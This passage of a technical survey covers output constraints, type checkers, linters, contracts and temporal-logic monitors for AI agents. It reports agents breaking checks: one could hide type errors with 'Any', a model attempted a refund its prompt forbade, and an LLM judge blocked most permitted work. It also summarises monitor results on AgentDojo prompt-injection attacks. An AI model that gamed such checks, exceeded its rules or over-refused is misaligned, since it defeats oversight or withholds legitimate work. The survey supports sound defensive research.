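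Ray's larger experiment used three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and 1,000 problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Constrained decoding raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers produced without the constraint were in malformed JSON, which a program could not have used. The share of answers that were both valid and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. The share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, so a validator would have caught almost none of the errors under constrained decoding.

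The average also hides differences between models. The two Qwen models produced fewer usable answers under the constraint, while SmolLM2-1.7B produced more because it often wrote malformed JSON without the constraint. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the loss was not limited to the smallest models.

### When the loss appears

The effect of JSON output on accuracy seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the task. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked four models to solve maths problems either in free text or in a detailed JSON format described in the prompt. On 100 grade-school problems, JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. On 100 competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same in both formats (89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON), but GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with JSON and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 88.7%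 to 52.5%.

Haiku's loss was largely due to truncation, since many of its JSON answers hit the output length limit. This probably explains much of the conflict with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for the same model on a broader set of competition problems with a simpler format. GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even when Fan quadrupled its output limit. Stronger models may also lose accuracy on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 harder competition problems, a net difference of seven answers.

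Studies disagree about whether asking for a format or masking lowers scores more. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models and found that asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6. Verma found almost the reverse on 200 grade-school maths problems. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4, while masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3.

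Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Asking for JSON raised its accuracy by 4.2 points in Verma's test but lowered it by 9.1 points on Lee and colleagues' competition problems, or by 15.6 points with masking. This fits Fan's finding that accuracy falls more on harder tasks, although Verma's test and Lee and colleagues' also used different prompts and schemas. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to tool calls, where a constraint can determine which answers are possible as well as how the model writes them.

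Strict formats can lower accuracy, partly because they can leave the model no room to work out the answer. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its solution as a tool call, the model usually wrote only the arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Letting models reason in free text before writing JSON recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Ray found a similar pattern in a small test of four models, where accuracy was 26.8% when the schema allowed only an answer and 40.7% when the models could reason first. For the refund agent, this means letting the model work out the amount before the constraint takes effect.

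### Gains and their limits

Constraints help most when a model produces the right content in the wrong format. Chavan tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of outputs were valid without constraints, and all were valid with them. The average content score of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 0.771 to 0.986 with XGrammar. On one task, two models had written prices as text, like the `"30"` in the refund call, and the constraint fixed every price.

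Schema constraints could not supply a missing action. Another task required a web search and an email, but Qwen3-0.6B made only the search call, with or without constraints. The output was still valid because the schema required only at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It got full marks because the scorer only checked whether the arguments were present.

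Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so masking each position separately can produce an invalid combination. For example, "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, but taking the first character of one and the second of the other can give "..". *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) therefore applies the constraint to the whole sequence at each step. This raised the accuracy of the model Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% on part of the Berkeley leaderboard, when the model always chose its most probable output.

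Restricting a model's output to a fixed set of options can make it worse at declining to call a tool. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models a list of ten tools and the option "None", and tested each model in English and Korean on 200 requests that needed a tool and 200 that did not. Restricting the output to these eleven options improved tool selection over free text in all six combinations of model and language. But it clearly reduced correct use of "None" in four of them, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased it in none. The constraint did turn 698 wrong answers into a correct "None", but in 545 of those cases the free-text output had contained no readable answer.

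## Type checks and linting of code that agents write

If the agent writes the shop's refund code instead of calling a refund tool, its output is a program, and a JSON schema cannot describe which programs are acceptable. Type checkers and linters can examine such code without running it.

### A type checker on a refund function

Here is a refund function in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

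```typescript
function refundDue(paid: number, price: number, refunded: number): number {
  const left = paid - refunded;
  return Math.min(price, left);
}
```

The function receives the customer's payment, the price of the returned item and the total of any earlier refunds. It returns the item's price or the money left to refund, whichever is smaller. For order A17, the refund is $30, the smaller of $30 and $80.

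The type checker parses this text into a syntax tree, where each operation is a node with its operands below it, and works upward from the operands. The function declares `paid` and `refunded` as numbers. Subtracting one number from another gives a number, so the checker infers that `left` is a number even though nobody declared its type. `Math.min` accepts numbers and returns a number, which matches the declared result, so the function passes. The same procedure rejects these pieces of code:

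| Code | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|
| `refundDue("80", 30, 0)` | The first argument is text |
| `refundDue(80, 30)` | The third argument is missing |
| `return Math.min(prise, left)` | No variable has the name `prise` |
| `return "$" + left` | The result is text, but the function declares a number |

If the agent writes `Math.max` instead of `Math.min`, the function returns $80 for order A17 and still passes the type check, because `Math.max` also takes and returns numbers. The checker would accept `paid + refunded` for the same reason, or a price in cents where the function takes dollars. A developer can make the checker catch the last mistake by declaring separate types for dollars and cents, but no ordinary type specifies how much the shop owes this particular customer.

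Type checkers also depend on type annotations, which are optional in Python. *Navigating the Python Type Jungle* (2025) reports that Mypy, the original Python type checker, relies heavily on annotations that developers supply. *Combining Type Inference and Automated Unit Test Generation for Python* (2025) cites a study of 9,655 Python projects in which only about 7% used them. An agent can add the missing annotations, but it can also write `Any`, which is compatible with every type. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) notes that a standalone `Any` can suppress a checker's alarms. An agent told to remove all type errors could therefore use `Any` to hide them instead of fixing them.

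### Linters and syntax trees

A project can forbid `Any` with a linter, which searches the syntax tree for nodes of a particular form. Linters can also enforce rules that only one project has. Suppose the shop keeps its database code in a folder called `data` and the code for its web pages in a folder called `web`. The developers want to redesign pages without breaking the database code, so the data layer may not import the web layer:

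```
for each file F under data/:
    tree = parse(F)
    if parsing failed:
        report F as "could not be determined"
        continue with the next file
    for each import node N in tree:
        target = the file that N.path points to, starting from F
        if target is under web/:
            report F, N.line, "data/ may not import web/"
```

If `data/orders.ts` contains the line `import { showRefund } from "../web/refundPage"`, the parser produces an import node with that path. The linter resolves the path to a file under `web/` and reports the line. A plain text search for `web/` would also report a comment that mentions the folder.

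The rule misses indirect imports, such as when `data/orders.ts` imports a file under `shared/` that imports the refund page. A stricter version would follow the whole chain of imports. The rule also misses paths that the program assembles at runtime, because the syntax tree doesn't contain the finished path. An agent can also comply with the rule but defeat its purpose by copying the page's code into `data/`.

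The branch for failed parsing matters in practice. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a blog post about the commercial analyser Coverity, explains that even finding a company's code was hard because companies use so many different build tools. Coverity's developers solved this by intercepting the system calls that a build makes, but they also had trouble getting the code to parse.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) uses Semgrep, a linter that searches code for patterns, to compare contributions by agents and people. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security-related findings as people did, and 1.51 times as many high-severity ones. A finding is only a pattern match and may be harmless. Agents' contributions later needed bug fixes at 1.51 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16). They needed security fixes at 1.20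 times the human rate, but the interval (0.82 to 1.75) is compatible with no difference, and some security faults may not have been found yet.

### Soundness and completeness

Soundness and completeness apply to analysers much as they do to oracles. A sound analyser never misses a faulty program, and a complete one never raises a false alarm. But an oracle judges a single run, while an analyser should accept a program only if no possible run has the fault. By Rice's theorem, except in trivial cases, no analyser that always gives an answer can be both sound and complete for a fault in a program's behaviour. The terms can be confusing because a "sound" dynamic analysis, which examines running programs, is typically one that warns only of true bugs (Smaragdakis, 2016).

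A sound analyser has to account for every possible execution. Livshits, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, explain that it stays tractable by over-approximating, which means that it also models behaviour that never occurs. The TypeScript checker does this with the possible paths through a function:

```typescript
function restockingFee(damaged: boolean): number {
  if (damaged) return 0;
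  if (!damaged) return 5;
}
```

One of the two conditions always holds, so the function always returns a number. Under strict settings, the checker still rejects the function because it allows for the case where both conditions are false and the function returns nothing. The agent can remove this false alarm by deleting the second condition.

TypeScript's checker also misses faults. The standard function for reading JSON returns a value of type `any`, so the checker accepts `refundDue(order.paid, order.price, 0)` whatever the order contains. If `order.paid` is the text "eighty", `refundDue` returns a value that is not a number. A sound checker would have to reject this code until the developer proved that the field holds a number, for example by validating each order against a schema when it arrives.

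Many designers deliberately let their checkers miss some errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) lists the benefits as more automation, better performance, fewer false alarms and less annotation work. False alarms can make a tool nearly useless. *Reflective Unit Test Generation for Precise Type Error Detection* (2025) reports that PyInder, an advanced checker for Python, gave tens of thousands of warnings but identified only 34 real type errors. An agent that tried to resolve every warning would mostly be changing correct code.

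Ordinary Python type checkers miss faulty programs written by language models and flag correct ones. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, tested Mypy and Pyright on programs that six models wrote for three benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, Pyright flagged 70% of Claude 3's faulty programs, and 61% of the programs it flagged were faulty. On BigCodeBench, which draws on many more libraries, it flagged only 20% of the faulty programs, and 32% of the programs it flagged were faulty. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

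Better tools could close only part of this gap. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 600 failures of the kind that occurs when a model invents a library feature. They judged that static analysis could catch at most 77% of them on DS-1000 and 48.5% on BigCodeBench. Some of the others depended on the input data, and some came from vague requests or faulty test code. The checkers missed one program that passed a list of pairs to a function that needs a one-dimensional array, because the library's type descriptions did not specify the number of dimensions.

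### Enforcing types during generation

A type checker normally runs on a complete program. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) applies TypeScript's type rules while the model is still writing. On average, 94% of the compile errors in the tested models' TypeScript were type errors and only 6% were syntax errors, so enforcing only the language's grammar would prevent few of them.

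Their method draws one token from the model and tests whether the program can still become well typed with that token added. If it can't, the method sets the token's probability to zero and draws another. An ordinary type checker can't do this because an unfinished expression may still change its type. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. A comma here would end the argument while it is still a number, but `.toString()` would convert it to text. The method searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current type to the required one, and allows only tokens that keep such a chain possible.

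Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions or translated them from Python, the type constraint cut compile errors by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, for example from 69.5% to 71.2% when Gemma 2 27B wrote HumanEval programs. That share rose more when models repaired programs that did not compile, by an average of 37% in relative terms. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

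Because their software supports only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and generated a new one under the constraint only when the first failed to compile. A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so the constraint could only increase the number of correct programs or leave it unchanged. The failed programs also got a second attempt that the unconstrained condition lacked, which may account for part of the gain.

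### The alignment problem

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used the same constraint and the same six models but constrained every program from the start. It compared about 104,000 programs across 24 combinations of model, benchmark and temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are). Unconstrained generation gave significantly more correct programs in 22 combinations, and the other two showed no significant difference. The table gives results for three models on HumanEval at the lowest temperature.

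| Model | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Compiles, unconstrained | Compiles, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7% | 32.0% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3% | 46.5% | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3% | 72.3% | 98.1% | 90.9% |

Some constrained programs failed to compile because the model reached the limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens before finishing.

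Biagiola and colleagues explain the loss with three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write (*M*), those that are valid in the target language (*T*) and those that the constraint permits (*C*). They define alignment as the size of the sets' overlap divided by the size of their union, |*M* ∩ *C* ∩ *T*| / |*M* ∪ *C* ∪ *T*|. The loss arises when the constraint rejects valid programs that the model is likely to write, which makes it incomplete in the sense defined above for analysers.

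One missing feature is the forward reference, where a program calls a function that it defines further down. In one HumanEval problem, Gemma 2 2B wrote a correct solution that calls `isPalindrome` and defines it afterwards. The constraint blocks this call because the function does not exist yet. After `is`, the model can only complete an existing name, such as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the model repeated itself until it reached a limit.

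The constraint's type checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compilable programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote for HumanEval without constraints. The checker's incompleteness may not explain the whole loss in accuracy, though. In the Qwen2.5 32B row of the table, accuracy fell by 10 points, but time and token limits stopped only 3.5% of the constrained programs. Bugs that crashed the constraint software caused some of that loss.

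Biagiola and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in a second experiment with TOML, a simple format for configuration files. When they applied a constraint that permits all TOML syntax, the share of Gemma 2 2B's files that exactly matched the reference solution rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B gained one point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, stayed at 62.5%. They then made the constraint incomplete by forbidding the optional space before an equals sign. Exact matches fell to 28.6% for Gemma and 1.9% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, while Qwen2.5 32B changed little. Forbidding comments did no harm, so the damage depends on how often a model uses the forbidden feature. This is good evidence that an incomplete constraint can ruin output, although the experiment tested syntax and not types.

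Biagiola and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 32B to fit the constraint by rewarding it for programs that the constraint accepts, which raised its constrained score on HumanEval from 72.3% to 77.6%. The retrained model still scored 82.0% without the constraint.

The other remedy is to make the constraint more complete. *ChopChop* (2025) presents a framework for constraining the meaning of code and proves that if the test on unfinished programs never wrongly rejects one, constrained generation can still produce every valid program that the sampling settings allow. Such a test is hard to write for a full language. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes type-constrained generation as deliberately giving up completeness, and Mündler and colleagues note that the TypeScript compiler has over 427,000 lines of code.

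The two studies' results are compatible. A type constraint can fix programs that fail to compile, but applying it to every program breaks valid ones. This tradeoff gets worse as models improve, because they make fewer type errors for the constraint to prevent. A developer using an incomplete constraint should therefore let the model write its first attempt without it, and apply it only to a second attempt after a compile error.

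### Generative Compilation

Four of the researchers who developed the type constraint later worked on *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), which instead checks unfinished programs with the ordinary compiler for Rust, a language with especially strict rules about memory. The method makes the unfinished code a complete program by closing open brackets and filling gaps with placeholders that fit any type. If the compiler finds an error, the model starts again using the error message.

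In one example, a model stores a reference to the start of a message, deletes that part, and then begins to use the reference. Rust forbids this, and the compiler can report the conflict before the model finishes the line. The model can then go back and store a copy instead. A constraint on tokens could only block the next token, without giving the model a reason or letting it change the earlier line.

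Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues designed the method to be complete, meaning that it never rejects a program that the model could still finish correctly. They proved this for a small formal version of Rust and argue informally that it holds for the full language. Because of this design, the method reports some errors late. When code calls a function that does not exist yet, as in the `isPalindrome` example, the method raises no error until the model can no longer define that function.

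In the evaluation, seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, translated C libraries into Rust and wrote small tools using recently changed library functions. The table shows averages over the 14 combinations of model and task type.

| Compiler feedback | Does not compile | Passes the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After the program is finished | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| During and after writing | 13.1% | 63.0% |

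Most of the improvement came from ordinary compiler feedback, and early feedback added 3.5 percentage points to the share of programs that passed the tests. The effect of early feedback varied between models. On the tasks with changed library functions, GLM 5.2 rose from 53.3% to 71.7%, while Qwen 3.5 9B fell from 48.3% to 41.7%, though this drop was not statistically significant.

Early feedback also shortened the error messages, from an average of 13.8 separate errors to 5.5, because one mistake had less time to cause others. In a separate test on 961 faulty files, the method typically reported an error 3 lines after its location, compared with 89 lines when the compiler waited for the whole file. The version with early feedback added an average of 135 seconds to each task, compared with 233 seconds for feedback after completion.

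The models worked in a fixed loop that compiled their code automatically. A coding agent that decides when to compile might gain less, since it can already check its work in small steps. The study also doesn't include constrained decoding as a comparison, because nobody has built a constraint that covers Rust's type and memory rules.

### OpenAI's custom linters

Compilers enforce the rules of a language, but a large project also needs its own rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven directed Codex to produce about a million lines of code, including tests and documentation.

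The team divided each business area of the product into six layers: types, configuration, data access (which the team calls "Repo"), services, runtime and user interface. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction along this order. Shared functions such as login and logging enter through a single interface. Custom linters and structural tests enforce these restrictions, much as the rule on `data/` and `web/` does for the shop. The linters, which Codex also wrote, enforce naming conventions, file size limits and a standard log format as well.

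The team writes the error messages as instructions, so the agent doesn't have to work out an acceptable fix from a prohibition alone. For the shop's rule, a message might read: "`data/orders.ts`, line 3: `data/` may not import `web/`. Move `formatAmount` to `shared/` and import it from there." When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into code. A later section covers experiments that return linter findings to agents.

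Lopopolo estimates that building the product took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. This is the company's own account, and nobody built the same product without the linters for comparison. The team also changed the documentation, gave Codex access to logs and had agents review each other's work, so it is impossible to tell how much the linters contributed. Lopopolo cautions that the results depend heavily on this project's structure and tools and may not generalise without a similar investment.

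*Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026), an outside commentary, notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler finds that the measures address internal quality and maintainability, but sees no verification that the product does what it should. The refund function with `Math.max`, for example, could pass every layer and naming rule. Lopopolo does describe Codex operating the application to reproduce bugs and test its repairs, but gives no figures for how often faults remained. Böckeler also doubts that adding layer and naming rules to an older codebase would always be worth the effort, and compares it to running a static analysis tool there for the first time and "drowning in alerts".

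## Contracts on single actions and on their order

A schema can cap a refund at $500, but it cannot compare the refund with the customer's payment or check whether the agent verified the customer's identity first. A contract can do both because the program that checks it also reads stored data and earlier calls.

### Four conditions on a refund

Contracts go back to a notation that the computer scientist Tony Hoare published in 1969. In this notation, {*P*} *C* {*Q*} means that if condition *P* holds before command *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then condition *Q* holds afterwards. *P* is the precondition and *Q* the postcondition. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer based a software design method on this idea and called it design by contract. The caller must meet the precondition, and the called function must then meet the postcondition, so a broken condition also shows whether the fault lies in the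 caller or the function.

An invariant is a condition that must hold before and after every call. A frame condition rules out side effects: nothing may change except what the postcondition mentions. Let `paid` be the customer's payment for an order, `refunded` the total refunded before the call, and `refunded′` the total afterwards. The shop could write these conditions for `refund(order, amount)`:

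| Condition | Formula | $300 on A17 | $80 on A17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | 0 < `amount` and `refunded` + `amount` ≤ `paid` | Fail | Pass |
| Postcondition | `refunded′` = `refunded` + `amount`, with exactly one new refund record | Not reached | Pass |
| Invariant | For every order, 0 ≤ `refunded` ≤ `paid` | Not reached | Pass |
| Frame condition | Nothing else in the database changes | Not reached | Pass |

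The contract accepts the $80 refund because shop policy limits refunds to the amount paid, and the customer paid $80. The shop owes only $30, but no condition checks for that amount. To reject the $80 refund, the precondition would have to require that the refund equal the price of the returned item, minus anything already refunded for it. The contract would then repeat the whole refund calculation, including any rules for shipping or damaged goods, and a mistake in those rules would make it reject correct refunds.

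The other three conditions catch faults that the precondition misses. If the payment system records one refund twice, the postcondition fails, and the fault is in the payment system, not the agent. Researchers use contracts in this way to find faults in benchmark tools, as a later section describes. The invariant catches an agent that bypasses the refund tool and edits the account directly. The frame condition catches a call that refunds the right amount but also changes the delivery address. The frame condition is the hardest of the four to check because a program has to compare everything before and after the call, or limit what the tool can write to.

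A precondition can also restrict where a refund is sent. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a rule from τ-bench that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a PayPal refund for a credit-card purchase, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, even though its prompt contained the rule. With a precondition that looked up the original payment method, the agent refused and transferred the customer to a person.

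### Checking a plan before it runs

Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, develops a contract for a payment function in stages. The first version declares only types, so it allows a transfer of any size. Marron then requires an amount above $0 and at most $100, and later replaces the fixed maximum with a limit that the user sets. The contract also lists the resources that the function may access, here only the payer's account. This list partly serves as a frame condition.

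The last version allows a transfer above the limit if a log of earlier events contains the user's approval for the same payee and amount. Only the software that runs the calls can add to this log, so an agent cannot forge an approval. Marron notes that this version still allows a double payment, because one approval satisfies the condition twice.

An agent may also write a script that makes several calls. In Marron's example, a model reads a message and works out half of a restaurant bill, and the script transfers that amount. A check at the transfer would stop an excessive payment, but the script might already have taken other steps that are hard to undo. Marron therefore describes a tool, SUNDEW, that analyses the script before it runs. It returns either an input that would violate a precondition or a proof that no small input would.

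SUNDEW limits the size of the text and lists it considers, so Rice's theorem does not rule out the method. However, a larger input could still cause a violation. The method also requires the script to be in Bosque, Marron's own programming language.

### Rules about order

A run can break a rule even if every call in it would be acceptable on its own. In another τ-bench task that Kamath and colleagues describe, an agent opened a customer's order details before identifying her. Looking up an order is a normal part of the job, so a check on that call alone would not detect the violation.

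Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977, can express such rules. Its original form describes runs that never end, but a later version covers finite traces. Each formula is true or false at a given call in the trace:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* ("next") | There is a next call, and *p* holds there |
| F *p* ("eventually") | *p* holds at this call or a later one |
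| G *p* ("always") | *p* holds at this call and every later one |
| *p* U *q* ("until") | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every call before that |
| *p* W *q* ("weak until") | Either *p* U *q*, or *p* holds to the end of the trace |

Let `verified` hold at a call that successfully checks the identity of the customer who placed the order, `refund` at a successful refund call, and `confirmed` at a call that sends the customer a confirmation. The shop's rules then become:

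- **Identity is verified before any refund:** ¬`refund` W `verified`
- **Every refund is eventually confirmed:** G(`refund` → F `confirmed`)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The identity rule uses the weak "until" because some runs need neither a refund nor an identity check. The table shows how both rules apply to a run of five calls.

| Call | Identity rule | Confirmation rule |
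|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order A17 | Satisfied so far | Satisfied so far |
| 2. Verify the customer | Satisfied for good | Satisfied so far |
| 3. Refund $30 | Satisfied for good | Violated so far |
| 4. Close the return | Satisfied for good | Violated so far |
| 5. Send the confirmation | Satisfied for good | Satisfied so far |

After call 1, the agent could still break the identity rule by paying a refund next. Call 2 removes that possibility. Once the agent pays the refund at call 3, it must send a confirmation, which it does at call 5. The run then ends with both rules satisfied. If the agent had swapped calls 2 and 3, it would have broken the identity rule as soon as it paid the refund.

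These formulas are still too loose for an agent that handles several orders. One confirmation at the end would satisfy the confirmation rule for ten refunds, and one identity check would allow refunds for every customer. A developer can fix this by tracking each order separately. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does the same for travel bookings, where checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

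### Safety, liveness and unfinished runs

The identity rule is a safety property: every run that violates it contains a call after which nothing later can undo the violation. A monitor, a program that checks a run while it happens, can therefore detect the violation when the agent proposes that call and block the call. The confirmation rule is a liveness property. A confirmation could still follow however long the agent waits, so a monitor can report a violation only when the run ends.

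A monitor that could only return pass or fail would mishandle the example after call 3. A fail would stop a correct run before the agent could send the confirmation, while a pass would hide that a confirmation is due. Four verdicts avoid this. Three appear in the table, and the fourth, "violated for good", applies to the identity rule if the agent pays a refund before verifying the customer. "Violated so far" differs from "could not be determined" because the monitor has all the existing evidence, but the agent has not finished.

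A developer can make a liveness rule enforceable by adding a deadline. G(`refund` → X `confirmed`) requires the confirmation to be the next call after the refund, so a monitor can block any other call, though this would also block the harmless call that closes the return. If a duty is still open when the agent tries to end the run, MENTOR instead blocks that call and advises the agent on how to fulfil the duty.

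### AgentLTL

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal logic to score how an agent reached its answer. In the paper's example, two runs give the same answer to a question about a codebase. The first searches the code and reads a file before answering, while the second answers without looking at any code. A check on the answer passes both runs, but a rule requiring a search before the answer fails the second.

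Their main benchmark has twelve kinds of workflow, such as processing every item in a list, with tools that do simple arithmetic. A program produces a reference solution for each task and turns it into rules about which tools to call, in what order, how often and with which arguments. Each rule has a weight, and an agent's compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules it didn't break. The table shows five of the seven models, each with 360 runs and no enforcement. The last column gives the share of checks on the overall order of calls that each model passed.

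| Model | Correct answers | Compliance score | Order checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 0.909 | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 0.735 | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.831 | 45.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 0.789 | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 0.874 | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually got the right answer while breaking the rules, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B mostly followed the procedure but often got the answer wrong. A score based on answers alone would hide both patterns. However, the arithmetic tools do not change stored data, so some violations, such as processing the third item in a list before the second, may be harmless, unlike paying a refund before checking who requested it.

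Elkoussy and Perez also used the rules to block calls. When the monitor blocked a call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated the call, compliance rose for five of the seven models. A stricter version ended the run after repeated violations, and three models scored lower with it than without enforcement.

AgentLTL's shorthand for one tool coming before another is false if either tool is never called. If the shop used it for the identity rule, a conversation in which the customer only asked about opening hours would count as a violation. The weak "until" avoids this.

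In a separate test, three models had to find where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python projects. A rule required every file path, name or number in the answer to appear in some tool's output. With an ordinary prompt, 49.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's answers were correct, but all of those broke the rule. With a stricter prompt to answer from the evidence or refuse, compliance rose, but mostly because the models refused more often, and a refusal passes automatically when it contains no names to check.

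### ContrAgent and assume-guarantee contracts

An agent may break a rule because another system gave it bad data. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use assume-guarantee contracts to separate such cases from the agent's own errors. A contract specifies what the agent's environment must provide (the assumption) and what the agent must then do (the guarantee). For example, the assumption could be that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorized amount. If the service fails, the agent's refund does not violate the contract.

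Their system, ContrAgent, handles each proposed call as follows:

1. It evaluates the basic conditions, such as whether the call is a refund and whether the amount is within the limit.
2. It rewrites each temporal formula into what the rest of the run must still satisfy. After a refund, for example, the confirmation rule becomes "a confirmation must follow, and every later refund needs one too".
3. If a formula becomes false, it blocks the call and removes it from the monitored trace.
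4. It tells the agent which contract the call violated and, where possible, what to do first.

The rewritten formula keeps all the information needed from earlier calls, so a check does not take more computation as the run gets longer.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for seven customer-service settings, including a bank and a hotel. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks per setting. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks where the forbidden action did not go through.

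| Method | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| LLM judge on every call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The LLM judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most of the permitted work. ContrAgent's extra time is small compared with the 1.96 seconds that a task typically took without any procedure. Most of that extra time probably comes from what the agent does after a block, since the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call on another benchmark. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the safety of the prompt method fell to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, because blocking bad calls does not make the agent more capable.

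Results were less favourable when Xiao and colleagues replayed the contracts on 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that had violated a procedure. The contracts caught 75.1% of them, and the researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught only 54.7% of 95 such runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 98% safety in the live test, so the live result may depend on the choice of tasks. The contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of 23 models. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

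Contracts can also score finished runs, but the score may depend on a single rule. In recorded runs from τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. No task had four successful attempts that also followed every rule. The same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in one turn, was broken in 97% to 99% of the otherwise successful runs. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful and compliant attempts rose from 0% to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A shop would probably care much less about this rule than about the identity check.

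### What recorded runs leave out

A monitor can apply a rule about past events only if the trace records them. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in emails and other data that the agent reads. They wrote five general rules that require approval before risky actions, such as deleting data or sending money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0 to 37.8).

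The false alarms occur because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user writes one message at the start and cannot approve anything later. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore forbids every transfer, and the rules fired on 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. The rules also fired on 71.8% of 483 recorded attacks from a second benchmark, STAC, but STAC has no harmless runs, so this result doesn't measure false alarms.

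A rule that uses more of the record can be more precise. When Kekatos and colleagues flagged only transfers to payees who did not appear in earlier account data, false alarms from the transfer rule fell from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Xiao and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 0.8% on AgentDojo, but their contracts took each task's legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real agent would not have.

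Approvals can be easy to record. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before changing anything, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before the change. But none of the attack benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues examined records the time of each call, so they could test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they wrote themselves.

### Contracts around model calls

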